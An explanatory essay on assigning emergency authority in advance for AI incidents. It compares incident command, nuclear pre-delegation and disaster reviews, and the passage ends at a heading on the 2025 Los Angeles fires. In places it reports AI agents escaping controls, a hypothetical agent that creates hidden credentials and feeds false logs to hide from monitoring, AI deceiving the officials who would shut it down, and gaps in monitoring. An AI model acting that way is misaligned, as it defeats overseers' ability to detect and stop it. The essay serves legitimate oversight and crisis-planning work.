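# Emergency authority assigned in advance: incident command and nuclear pre-delegation as models for AI crisis response

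## What has to be decided in an AI emergency

Emergency authority assigned in advance is an organisation's permission to act in a crisis, granted before the crisis begins. Fire services, reactor operators and nuclear forces decide beforehand who may act, on what conditions and for how long, because the people closest to the danger may have only minutes and no way to reach anyone senior. AI developers and governments faced the same problem in 2026. OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face, an AI platform, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In June, a US Commerce Department order in effect took Anthropic's two newest AI models offline worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

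Stopping an AI system takes several decisions: which system, which copy of it, by what means, at whose expense and on how much evidence.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Developers train it on large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers that fix the strength of the connections inside it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models that exist at the time. Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. For frontier models, this mostly happens in data centres, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as large collections of networked, high-power servers.

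Stopping inference stops the model from producing anything, but the weights survive, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can start it again. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), and no order to the developer can recall those copies. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, that the sites able to run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to detect than the sites that could have produced it.

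*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or handing work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for a person after each answer, an agent keeps working, so any harm it causes can grow while people discuss what to do about it.

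### What counts as an incident, and as loss of control

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a widely applicable definition of an AI incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms but has not yet done so is an AI hazard.

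Many of the hardest decisions come at the hazard stage, when no one has been harmed. A responder can err by failing to halt a dangerous system (a missed stop) or by halting a safe one (a false stop).

"Loss of control" is a narrower term than "incident", and its boundaries are less settled. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines it as situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system that acts on its own, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues adopt that definition and separate loss of control from misuse and ordinary system failure, for the practical reason that those have an owner whom an official can order to act.

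Other definitions set different thresholds. The chapter on the subject by Bengio and colleagues requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", while the condition in their glossary is "no clear path to regaining control". A case where the path is clear but ruinous, such as blacking out a city, meets the first definition but not the second. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, surveyed the literature and found the definitions too diverse to yield a common one. It distinguishes three degrees: "deviation", which does little damage and is easy to interrupt; "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but still possible to interrupt; and "strict" loss of control, which is severe and persistent. The power to stop a system is most useful in the bounded case, because once control is lost in the strict sense, stopping the system may no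 longer be possible.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9917, is worded far more broadly than the definitions above. Its loss-of-control scenarios include any case in which a covered AI system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that changed one of its own safety restrictions without permission could meet that test but fall far short of the other definitions.

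These differences matter because the definition will often also serve as the trigger, the event or finding that brings an emergency authority into force. If the trigger is broad, somebody will get the authority early and often, but if it is narrow, they may not get it until it is too late to help.

### The actions open to a responder

Most of the available actions are much milder than shutting a system down. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien and colleagues, recommended that frontier developers build the capacity to quickly restrict some or all users' access to some or all of a released model's functions. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a range of actions, from restricting particular users, to limiting how often they may use the model, to restricting a capability or type of use, and finally to shutting the model down. The House bill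 has a similar graded list, which includes slowing inference, cutting the computing power a system receives, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that companies have already withdrawn access to models in comparatively minor incidents.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for playbooks that set out when to freeze fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), when to disable the interface that outside software uses to access a model, and when to return to an earlier version. It recommends validating the playbooks in exercises before organisations adopt them widely.

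Once the developer's own measures fail, others control the remaining ways to stop a system. Colgan and colleagues rank these in six levels, from the most precise and least disruptive to the least precise and most disruptive. In their table, a deployer is the firm that puts a model to use, a transit provider carries traffic between networks, and a colocation operator rents out space and power for other people's servers.

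| Rung | Action | Who controls it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
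| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | One missed network path is a problem; legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent reaches computers outside US jurisdiction |

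Automated monitoring, the mildest response, is already unreliable. Anthropic ran its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks designed to test it, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 of the 40 every time. Cutting grid power to data centres, the most drastic response, is also weaker than it looks. There are legal obstacles to ordering a cut, and on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

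Colgan and colleagues illustrate the escalation with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased servers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. Withdrawing credentials fails because nobody has a complete list of them. Shutting down the model fails because the licence gave the original developer no operational control over the altered version. The agent also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

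In *AI Kill Switches*, a November explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) match the remedy to the incident rather than going up a ladder one rung at a time. They describe levels of intervention from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch but may have had no part in making the AI. Interventions at every level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections among many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. An intervention's rung on the ladder is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does. Closing a popular model to all its users (rung 3) could disrupt far more people than closing one small facility (rung 4).

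Anyone who issues a shutdown order therefore needs answers to the questions Feldgoise and colleagues list: where the incident originates, which remedy would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that remedy and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Answering the third requires a good telephone list, which someone can compile long before an emergency.

### Why shared oversight can be slow

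The developer's control ends at rung 3. Above that, stopping the system depends on companies and officials who may never have dealt with one another. Colgan and colleagues name four ways the upper part of the response can fail before anyone turns to the power supply: the developer is unwilling to act, is unable to act, has had its systems turned against it, or cannot get timely agreement that the system has crossed the threshold. A capable AI system could help cause all four, for example by persuading or deceiving the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

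Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran simulated crises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and reported the results in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each exercise, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional, state-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help.

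*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, with players in the roles of the US president's top security officials. The scenario began with a huge cyberattack, and players learned a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Players said they wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis.

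These are short discussions with nothing real at stake, and a group deliberated in every session. They show what officials argue about, but they cannot show that a single person would have decided sooner or better with the same poor information.

Each party may also wait for another to act. A cloud provider may assume that the developer is handling the problem, the developer may assume that the deployer is watching its own agent, and a government agency may expect to hear from any of them. This is an inference from how the ladder divides control, and the exercises did not measure it. It explains why the number of people who can stop a system is a poor guide to how likely they are to stop it.

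Uncertain evidence slows decisions further. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. None of the studies showed convincingly that its findings carry over to real use. The assessment covers models only up to mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. Experts also disagree about whether models have situational awareness (the ability to use information about themselves and their circumstances). Uuk and colleagues lean against the claim, whereas Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models were starting to show instances of it reliably. If specialists with months to read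 the studies disagree on this, a committee in the middle of an incident probably will too. The committee would also have to argue about when to act, because Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Organisations in other fields have dealt with slow agreement in four ways, and each solves a different problem.

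Incident command determines who directs the response, but it does not by itself suspend any law. When several crews arrive at a warehouse fire, one officer becomes the incident commander, sets the objectives and assigns the work until someone relieves that officer or the incident ends.

Pre-delegation is permission, given before a crisis, for a subordinate to take a specified action without asking if specified conditions arise. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if they could not reach him in time. An AI company could pre-authorise a much less drastic action by letting the engineer on the night shift halt a model when a particular alarm sounds.

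Emergency powers require a decision about which ordinary rules stop applying, and for how long, regardless of who directs the response. After a hurricane, for example, a governor may declare an emergency and suspend the licensing requirements that prevent out-of-state nurses from working there.

An automatic trigger acts without a person deciding at that moment. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, shuts the reactor down when instruments register a reading outside set limits. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses reactor shutdowns and stock-market trading halts as models for "circuit-breakers" against accidental loss of control, as when many AI systems interact faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the systems from each other ends the incident. For a system that works to defeat its overseers, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate, authorised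 escalation, because the system adapts to each countermeasure. The distinction is sensible, but responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, and players in the American exercises struggled with much the same uncertainty.

OpenAI's new procedure falls between a human decision and an automatic one. When its monitoring raises an alarm about an agent, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Axios reports. People may still decide, but this default rule sets what should happen if they do not. For severe cases, the company says it aims for shutdown with no human step.

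A single incident could involve all four arrangements. Software might pause one agent, the night engineer withdraw its credentials, an incident commander coordinate with the cloud provider, and a government use an emergency power to compel an uncooperative data centre to act. Having one arrangement does not provide the others. Appointing an incident commander does not give that person power over anyone else's servers, and a minister with sweeping legal powers may not know which data centre to close.

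The people who oversee AI therefore have to decide whether to name one decision-maker before an incident, which actions on the ladder that person may take and for how long, and who will review the decision afterwards.

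## How incident command gives one person temporary authority

The incident command system, the American standard for organising an emergency response under one commander, came out of a series of California wildfires in 1970. In 13 days the fires killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the fire agencies cooperated as well as they could, but many communication and coordination problems hampered them.

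In 1971, Congress funded the U.S. Forest Service to design a better firefighting system for southern California. The next year, two state agencies, three county fire departments and the Los Angeles city fire department joined the work, which became known as FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of California Organized for Potential Emergencies).

The U.S. Forest Service has listed what had been going wrong. Too many people reported to one supervisor. Agencies had different structures and terms, used incompatible radios, and hardly planned together. Information was missing or unreliable, and lines of authority were unclear. In the Forest Service's view, the worst problem was probably that nobody had made the objectives clear, and its list does not include a lack of legal power.

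The partners agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and had used parts of the system successfully on several wildfires by 1978. By 1981 the major fire agencies of southern California were using it widely, and increasingly for incidents other than fires. The national coordinating body for wildfire agencies then adopted it. In 2003 a presidential directive created the National Incident Management System, which includes incident command, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019). Federal law and that directive still require the Interior Department to use the national system, according to the department's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026).

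### How the organisation works

Unity of command means that each person reports to only one supervisor, so a bulldozer driver does not get contradictory instructions from the county and the Forest Service. Span of control is the number of people one supervisor directs. FEMA says the best ratio is one supervisor to five people, but adds that effective responses often depart from it considerably. At that ratio, a commander can direct 5 people personally, 25 through one layer of supervisors and 125 through two.

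Command staff officers report directly to the commander. One handles public information, one deals with other agencies, and one monitors safety and can stop an unsafe act. The general staff are the section chiefs who run the response. Operations carries out the tactics, planning gathers information and prepares the action plan, logistics finds supplies and services, and finance tracks the costs. The commander can add a section for investigations, for example if the incident may be a crime.

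If a post on the general staff is empty, the commander does that job. This lets the system scale up and down. One officer may do everything at a small fire, then hand over functions one at a time as the fire grows. On a large incident, as FEMA puts it, the commander manages the organisation and not the incident. One person can therefore hold command without making every decision. For example, the operations chief can make quick changes to the plan without waiting for the commander.

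Work proceeds in operational periods, generally 12 to 24 hours long, each with its own action plan. The commander sets or revises the objectives, and the operations chief proposes tactics. The other chiefs work out what support the tactics need and confirm that they can provide it. The commander then approves the plan, and supervisors brief their crews at the start of the next period. FEMA tells staff not to delay planning meetings in the hope of better information.

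This cycle is far too slow for an AI agent that is breaking into computers now, or for OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The first minutes of a fire are a better comparison, when the commander makes a simple plan from incomplete information and gives it to the crews orally. The full cycle would be more useful later, when responders spend days finding copies of a model or replacing stolen credentials.

### The delegation of authority

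An incident commander's authority comes not from the title but from existing agency policy or a delegation by the official in charge of the place where the incident happens. On a wildfire, that official is the agency administrator, who is responsible for managing the land. The administrator gives the commander stated powers, with limits, through a document or rule called a delegation of authority.

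Administrators can delegate only the authority they have. According to the National Interagency Fire Center's *Delegation of Authority*, an older guide for officials in the American Southwest, only the person responsible for the land can delegate the management of a fire on it. The same limit would apply to the chief executive of an AI company, who could delegate authority only over the company's own systems.

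The guide includes a full sample letter, addressed by the administrator to the commander. Its main terms are as follows.

| Subject | Terms of the sample letter |
|---|---|
| Start | The commander takes over no later than a stated day and hour |
| Scope | Full authority over operations, within the law, current policy and the administrator's briefings |
| Spending | A dollar limit, which the commander may exceed by up to 10 percent if the fire stays inside the planned boundary |
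| Reporting | Costs by category, by 10 o'clock each morning |
| Supplies | Losses of equipment drawn from the store stay within 25 percent |
| Press and politics | The team deals with the press; all political contacts go to a district ranger |
| Land and wildlife | The team works with a named adviser to limit damage to watersheds and endangered species' habitat |
| Staff | The administrator hears personally about every personnel issue |
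| Review | A formal evaluation before the commander leaves, with a possible follow-up within 60 days |

The spending clause shows how closely an administrator can fit a limit to the circumstances. It allows for some error in the cost estimate, but only while the fire behaves roughly as expected. The administrator adds that saving money must not put firefighters or the public at risk, so the commander knows that safety takes priority if the two conflict.

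Some legal decisions are not the commander's to make. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026), the handbook for federal wildfire agencies, gives examples from land that the Interior Department manages. The commander must follow a process to get approval from the bureau that manages the land before using equipment that the Wilderness Act ordinarily prohibits. A commander who wants a dangerous area closed to the public must ask the bureau to do it.

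The Southwest guide warns that if such a letter is vague, the administrator cannot later hold the team to intentions that nobody wrote down, but if it is too restrictive, the team cannot respond when the fire changes. It therefore advises administrators to think hard before adding constraints to the strategy they have already chosen, and to make any they add clear and, where possible, measurable.

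Administrators can also change the terms during a fire. In the National Interagency Fire Center's *Sample Delegations of Authority Agency Administrator to IMT and Leader's Intent* (2023), one example letter gives a team authority over a fire, with space for restrictions on how the team may fight it. An amendment two days later authorises tracked vehicles to protect a particular cabin and leaves the other limits in place. A companion letter requires commanders to discuss any departure from the agreed strategy with the responsible officer in person.

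The current standard letter from the National Interagency Fire Center is much shorter. It gives the commander full authority over the people, equipment and spending directly associated with the incident and makes the commander accountable to the administrator. The commander signs to accept. A separate published decision, which administrators approve online, now contains the strategic direction, along with the estimated cost.

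Although incident command is meant to speed up decisions, the administrator keeps control of policy, partly for accountability. A visiting team will go home when the fire is under control, but the administrator will still have to answer for the forest. The administrator's choices are also often about values, such as how much damage to a river is worth accepting to save a row of houses, and expertise in fighting fires does not settle them. The arrangement also keeps politicians from telephoning the person managing the fire.

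Policy and operations overlap. Driving a bulldozer through a meadow is a tactic, but it may do damage that lasts for decades. The letter therefore lists in advance the tactics and places that need the administrator's approval. An AI company could do the same, for instance by letting the commander withdraw one agent's credentials freely but requiring a call to the chief executive before closing a model to all its users. The call would take time, so the company would also need a rule for when nobody answers.

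The wildfire agencies also keep some people at the fire who do not work for the commander. Resource advisers, who look after things such as archaeological sites and rare species, report to the administrator or the land bureau even when on the fireline. They give the administrator a source of information besides the commander's reports.

None of these sample letters sets a date on which the authority expires unless renewed. They set the hour at which authority begins, and it ends when the administrator approves a transfer of command. An Oregon form, *Delegation Of Authority* (2021), also calls for a process to close out the document and return command to local bodies. The main protection against drift is the published decision. The National Interagency Fire Center's standards require administrators to ensure that staff reassess it every 1 to 14 days. The standards also require a new decision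 if the fire leaves the planning area, outgrows the organisation managing it or looks likely to exceed the estimated cost.

A letter giving a commander authority with no end date is tolerable for a wildfire because everyone can see when the fire is out. An AI incident may have no clear end, since a copy of the model could still be running somewhere unknown. A commander with the same kind of letter could reasonably claim for months that the emergency was continuing.

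### One fire from the first engine to the handover

Federal agencies grade wildfires from type 5, the least complex, to type 1, the most complex. If lightning started a small fire in a national forest, command would move as follows under the 2026 standards.

The first qualified person at a fire takes command of the initial attack. For example, if the officer on the first engine to reach a type 5 fire is qualified to command it, that officer immediately becomes the incident commander. A type 5 fire normally needs two to six firefighters, who often contain it within a few hours. The delegation of authority may be oral for fires of types 3 to 5, so the officer does not have to wait for a letter.

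Then the wind rises and the fire outgrows the officer's qualifications. The standards require the officer to keep managing the incident, within their own capability, until a replacement takes over. This avoids a gap in command, but for a while the crews may have a commander who can do little more than keep them safe and slow the fire where possible.

A type 4 commander takes over with more crews. By the next day the fire needs a type 3 commander, who fills some of the staff posts and is no longer allowed to also lead a crew. The commander and the administrator now certify the fire's complexity together every day. Because the fire has escaped the initial attack, the administrator must also publish a decision setting out the strategy and estimated cost.

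If the fire becomes a type 1 or type 2 incident, the administrator can order a complex incident management team. The team has no authority when it arrives, and the local organisation stays in charge until its members have briefed their counterparts on the team, the administrator has signed the delegation and the agreed transfer time has arrived. Transfers should happen at the start of an operational period whenever possible, and everyone working on the fire hears about the change over the command radio frequencies. In the Forest Service, the administrator must also be qualified, and a type 1 fire requires the highest level of qualification.

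When the fire dies down, command goes back to the local unit by much the same process. The transfer plan covers the remaining work, local hazards, radio frequencies, the weather forecast, unpaid bills and meals for the people who remain. The administrator approves the date and time of the transfer. The team's commander receives a written performance evaluation before the team leaves, and the final version should follow within 60 days. The administrator judges the team mainly against the published decision and the delegation letter that gave it authority.

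Crews can name one person in charge at every point, but commanders get their authority in different ways. The officer on the first engine has it under a rule, set before the fire, that gives command to the first qualified person to arrive. The commander of the large team gets it from a letter written about that particular fire after it has started. Only the advance rule would help an AI company's night engineer in the opening minutes of an incident. A letter would suit the longer response, once there is time to write down what the commander may do.

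### When several agencies have a claim

Wildfires often cross boundaries between agencies. When one does, the neighbouring administrators can sign a joint delegation, a single letter that gives their authority to one commander. The National Interagency Fire Center's standard letter has room for the signatures of two administrators and one commander.

The other is unified command, in which several agencies with legal responsibility agree on one set of objectives and one plan. Each agency appoints its own commander, and the commanders work together at a single command post. In the Southwest sample letter, for example, the administrator appoints a commander for the national forest and adds that the fire will be under unified command with another agency.

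Unified command has no one "commander" at the top, according to FEMA. Its members manage the incident by objectives they have jointly approved, and each agency keeps authority over its own people and equipment. The members must also agree on who will head each section.

Lower down, unified command looks much more like single command. There is one action plan, one system for ordering supplies and one operations chief, who must have full authority to carry out the plan's tactics. A firefighter still has one supervisor and may not notice that the people at the top belong to different agencies.

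Unified command is weakest when its members disagree. FEMA's guide describes how they develop objectives collectively but names nobody to break a tie. This may not matter much for agencies fighting the same fire, which usually want roughly the same thing. But an AI developer, a cloud provider and a government could want very different things, particularly if a shutdown would cost one of them a lot of money. Unified command would give them a common plan only after they had agreed on what to do, and any of them could refuse.

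A joint delegation comes closer to having one decision-maker, but everyone with a necessary power must first sign it over. They are more likely to do so if they have already accepted the commander and the limits on the commander's authority. A joint delegation also gives the signatories less protection for their own interests, which is presumably why unified command exists. FEMA lists among the advantages of unified command that no agency's legal authority will be compromised or neglected.

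Even a sole commander has authority over only one incident. When several fires compete for the same aircraft, representatives of the agencies can meet as a multi-agency coordination group and decide which fire has priority. The group works through the dispatch centres and does not direct the teams on the ground. FIRESCOPE developed this arrangement alongside incident command because having one commander for each fire does not settle how to divide scarce aircraft between fires.

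### Incident command for computer systems

Software companies have borrowed the role of incident commander for outages. One engineer coordinates the response while others diagnose the fault and repair it. The roles are separate for the same reason as on a large fire. An engineer absorbed in a technical problem can't easily see what everyone else is doing.

Industrial firms have a version of this delegation for cyber incidents. The *ICS4ICS Delegation of Authority Template*, from the International Society of Automation, a professional body, advises a company to arrange the delegation with its top executives, who give every potential incident commander the authority to declare an incident and to spend enough to pay for the response. The list must include a primary, a secondary and a tertiary commander, so that the arrangement does not depend on one person being available.

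Unlike with a wildfire letter, the executives delegate before any incident occurs. They choose a short list of people, whose spending power may not take effect until somebody declares an incident. This is closer to what AI developers need, because a letter written during an attack would probably arrive too late.

The power to declare an incident is also more important here than at a fire. A fire crew can see that the trees are burning, but a strange pattern in a company's logs could be an attack, a fault or nothing, so somebody has to decide whether it is serious enough to activate the emergency arrangements. ISA's template gives that decision to the commander, which saves time but lets the same person declare the emergency and unlock the money for it. A company could reduce the risk by having another executive review each declaration soon afterwards.

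Authority to declare an incident and pay for the response does not by itself include authority to shut down a product. An AI company that copied the template would have to explicitly add that power and say whether it covers one agent, one customer or everyone who uses the model.

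## What after-action reports and studies show about incident command

Most evidence about how incident command works in practice comes from after-action reports, which describe what responders did, what failed and what should change. Reviews of five disasters between 2001 and 2025 show how well arrangements made in advance worked. In most of these disasters, a plan or directive had already named a leader, but the results ranged from an orderly response at the Pentagon to a school shooting where 376 officers gathered and nobody took charge.

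### The Pentagon and the World Trade Center in 2001

In July 2001, two months before the September 11 attacks, New York Mayor Rudolph Giuliani updated a directive that designated a lead agency to act as incident commander for each type of emergency. The 9/11 Commission found that responders followed it only to some degree. Everyone accepted that the fire department led, but police and fire chiefs ran separate command posts, and the city's emergency management office did little to connect them. No liaison officers from other agencies had reached the office's headquarters when it was evacuated at about 9:30 a.m.

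The separation mattered once the South Tower collapsed at 9:59. The officer running the police rescue teams' post saw it fall, and by 10:00 he had ordered his teams out of the North Tower and told them why. A fire chief leaving the North Tower lobby gave a similar order within a minute, but did not know that the South Tower had collapsed. Most of the evacuation instructions to firefighters did not mention the collapse. Some units stopped to rest or regroup, and others stayed to help people who could not walk. Police officers on their way down told firefighters to leave, but at least one firefighter later said he was not going to take that instruction from a cop. The North Tower fell at 10:28. The attack killed 343 firefighters, 37 Port Authority police officers and 23 city police officers.

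The 9/11 Commission declined to estimate how much harm the poor coordination did because there were too many variables. At least 24 of the at most 32 fire companies in the North Tower received the evacuation order by some means, and many of their members died because they delayed leaving. No police helicopter pilot predicted a collapse before the first tower fell.

Another airliner struck the Pentagon at 9:37, and the Arlington County Fire Department established command at 9:41. At 9:55 the incident commander, who had a clear view of the crash site, ordered everyone out of the impact area. Part of the building collapsed two minutes later, injuring no responders.

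Arlington County, the FBI and the Defense Department could each have claimed the lead at the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, because the county had a fire to fight, the FBI had a crime scene to investigate, and the Defense Department owned the building. But the county's after-action report describes people who already knew one another. Local governments around Washington had adopted a common version of incident command that March, and the FBI's Washington office had created a post for working with fire departments in 1998. Chris Combs, the agent who first represented the FBI at the command post, was a former New York firefighter who had taught at the local fire academies.

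Edward Plaugher, the county's fire chief, gave command to an assistant chief, James Schwartz, and spent his own time keeping the press and other distractions away from the command post. That evening, Schwartz told the organisations that they would move to unified command but that the fire department would keep the final say. This settled who would decide when the organisations disagreed, which FEMA's guide to unified command leaves out. The FBI took over command after ten days, and the Defense Department took back control a week later.

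Parts of the response were disorderly. The District of Columbia's fire department ignored the staging area and sent a contingent about three times as large as Arlington had requested, and its commanders operated independently throughout. When the FBI moved Combs to another site, coordination suffered until Schwartz asked for him back. Reports of incoming aircraft forced three evacuations, but no aircraft came. The county's reviewers recommended making every attempt to verify such threats, because unnecessary evacuations interrupted the rescue and tired the crews.

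The World Trade Center and the Pentagon both had a rule about who should lead, so the rule alone can't explain why the Pentagon response was better coordinated. The 9/11 Commission credited the Pentagon's success to trust among the responders, the use of incident command and a regional approach. It also warned that the two experiences were not comparable, because the Pentagon attack was a single incident, close to the ground, at a site that was fairly easy to seal off.

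### Hurricane Katrina in 2005

The National Response Plan, which took full effect in April 2005 and was in force when Hurricane Katrina struck, named two leaders. The federal coordinating officer, an existing post, had powers under the main disaster-relief law, including the power to commit federal money. The plan added a principal federal official, who was supposed to lead the federal response but could not give orders to the coordinating officer. An exercise that month, with people from 27 federal departments, revealed confusion about the two posts. According to *Failures in National Response Plan*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on the hurricane, little seems to have been done to resolve this before Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August.

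In Louisiana, state and federal officials did not set joint objectives until 11 September and had no joint action plan until 14 September, 16 days after Hurricane Katrina made landfall. William Lokey, the federal coordinating officer there, told Senate investigators that he had not been in charge of all federal operations in the field. So few of the state's emergency staff understood incident command that a consultant was teaching it to them two days after the storm.

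This confusion kept people in the New Orleans Superdome longer. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a House select committee, records that National Guard officers at the stadium believed the city police were in charge, while the senior police officer there believed the Guard was. Phil Parr, a FEMA official, worked most of a night with the Guard on a plan to empty the building by helicopter in about 30 hours. The head of the state's National Guard then told his officers to stop planning because an army general would be taking over the evacuation. Parr said this delayed the evacuation by 24 hours.

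Mississippi did better, and its state and federal leaders had a working unified command after two or three days of chaos. They credited earlier training across the state and the close relationship between Robert Latham, the state's emergency director, and William Carwile, the federal coordinating officer. Latham said that neither made a decision without the other knowing. But Mississippi also escaped the continuing dangers that New Orleans faced after the storm passed, so training can explain only part of the difference. Carwile saw a deeper problem in a system that builds up from local responders, because a catastrophe may leave no local response to build on.

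About three weeks after Vice Admiral Thad Allen became principal federal official, the government also made him federal coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. That ended the double leadership, but Carwile objected that an officer covering three states could not take a full part in the unified command that Mississippi had already built.

Some people did useful work outside the official structure. Lokey complained that General Russel Honoré accepted requests directly from local officials, but praised him for getting things moving. A Coast Guard captain thought that two separate air rescue commands divided the work effectively. The House committee still concluded that the overall search and rescue effort was uncoordinated, and that rescuers left some people on high ground for days without food or water.

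The plan named leaders months ahead without specifying which could overrule the other. A government that appointed an "AI incident lead" alongside an existing cybersecurity chief could easily make the same mistake.

### The Manchester Arena bombing in 2017

On 22 May 2017, a bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena in England. Inspector Dale Sexton, Greater Manchester Police's force duty officer, had initial command. He heard mistaken reports of gunshots and declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to an armed terrorist on the move. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), judged the declaration correct. But the force's plan required Sexton to tell the other emergency services, and he did not.

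Saunders found that Sexton, the police inspector in charge of the bombing response, had too many tasks (Jersey Evening Post, *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*). The overload affected who received information, what resources were available and what other commanders decided. A more senior tactical commander did not reach the scene until 52 minutes after the explosion.

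The other services had only partial information. They never gathered at one rendezvous point, and their control rooms had no shared radio channel, according to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*. IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response* reports that only one paramedic entered the scene in the first 40 minutes and that firefighters took two hours to arrive. The inquiry concluded that better coordination and less risk aversion might have saved one victim and possibly a second, Alalouff reported in the trade publication IFSEC Insider.

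The Independent reported that inspectors warned the police in November 2016, six months before the bombing, that the force's duty officer might be overwhelmed in a marauding firearms attack. The inquiry found that the force knew of the problem and failed to take adequate steps.

Sexton was the named commander, he was on duty and he acted, but the plan routed so much through him that the most important telephone call was not made. At the Pentagon, Plaugher and Schwartz split the work between them within minutes. An AI company's night engineer could face Sexton's problem if the plan required that engineer to diagnose an alarm, pause the model, warn the cloud provider and wake the chief executive. Software could send some of those warnings automatically, and a second person could make the calls.

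### The Uvalde school shooting in 2022

The school district in Uvalde, Texas, had a written plan that directed its police chief to take command in a shooting. On 24 May 2022 a gunman entered Robb Elementary School at 11:33 a.m. and killed 19 children and two teachers. The chief, Pete Arredondo, was among the first officers to enter the building, and he went in without his radios. Officers did not break into the classroom and kill the gunman until 12:50 p.m., 77 minutes after the gunman entered the school.

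That July, a committee of the Texas House of Representatives reported that 376 law enforcement officers had been at the scene. Arredondo told the committee that he had not considered himself the incident commander. He was acting as one of the responding officers, treating the gunman as barricaded and looking for keys to the room. Nobody else took command either, and not all the officers outside the classroom learned that children inside were telephoning for help. The US Justice Department's review, published in January 2024, also found that leaders failed to establish command, but concluded that the most significant failure was that officers did not recognise an active shooting and keep pushing towards the gunman.

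Since the Columbine school shooting of 1999, standard police training has taught officers to confront an active shooter at once, without waiting for a commander. A commander might have corrected the mistake at Uvalde, but officers would not have needed one for that first decision if they had followed this default rule.

The plan assigned command to the right kind of person, a trained officer who arrived almost immediately, but it had no effective provision for a chief who did not realise they were already in command. A simple remedy is to require the commander to announce the role aloud or by radio, and to let the next qualified person claim it if no announcement comes within a few minutes. Responders then don't have to infer from someone's rank or behaviour whether anybody is in charge.

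### The Los Angeles fires in 2025

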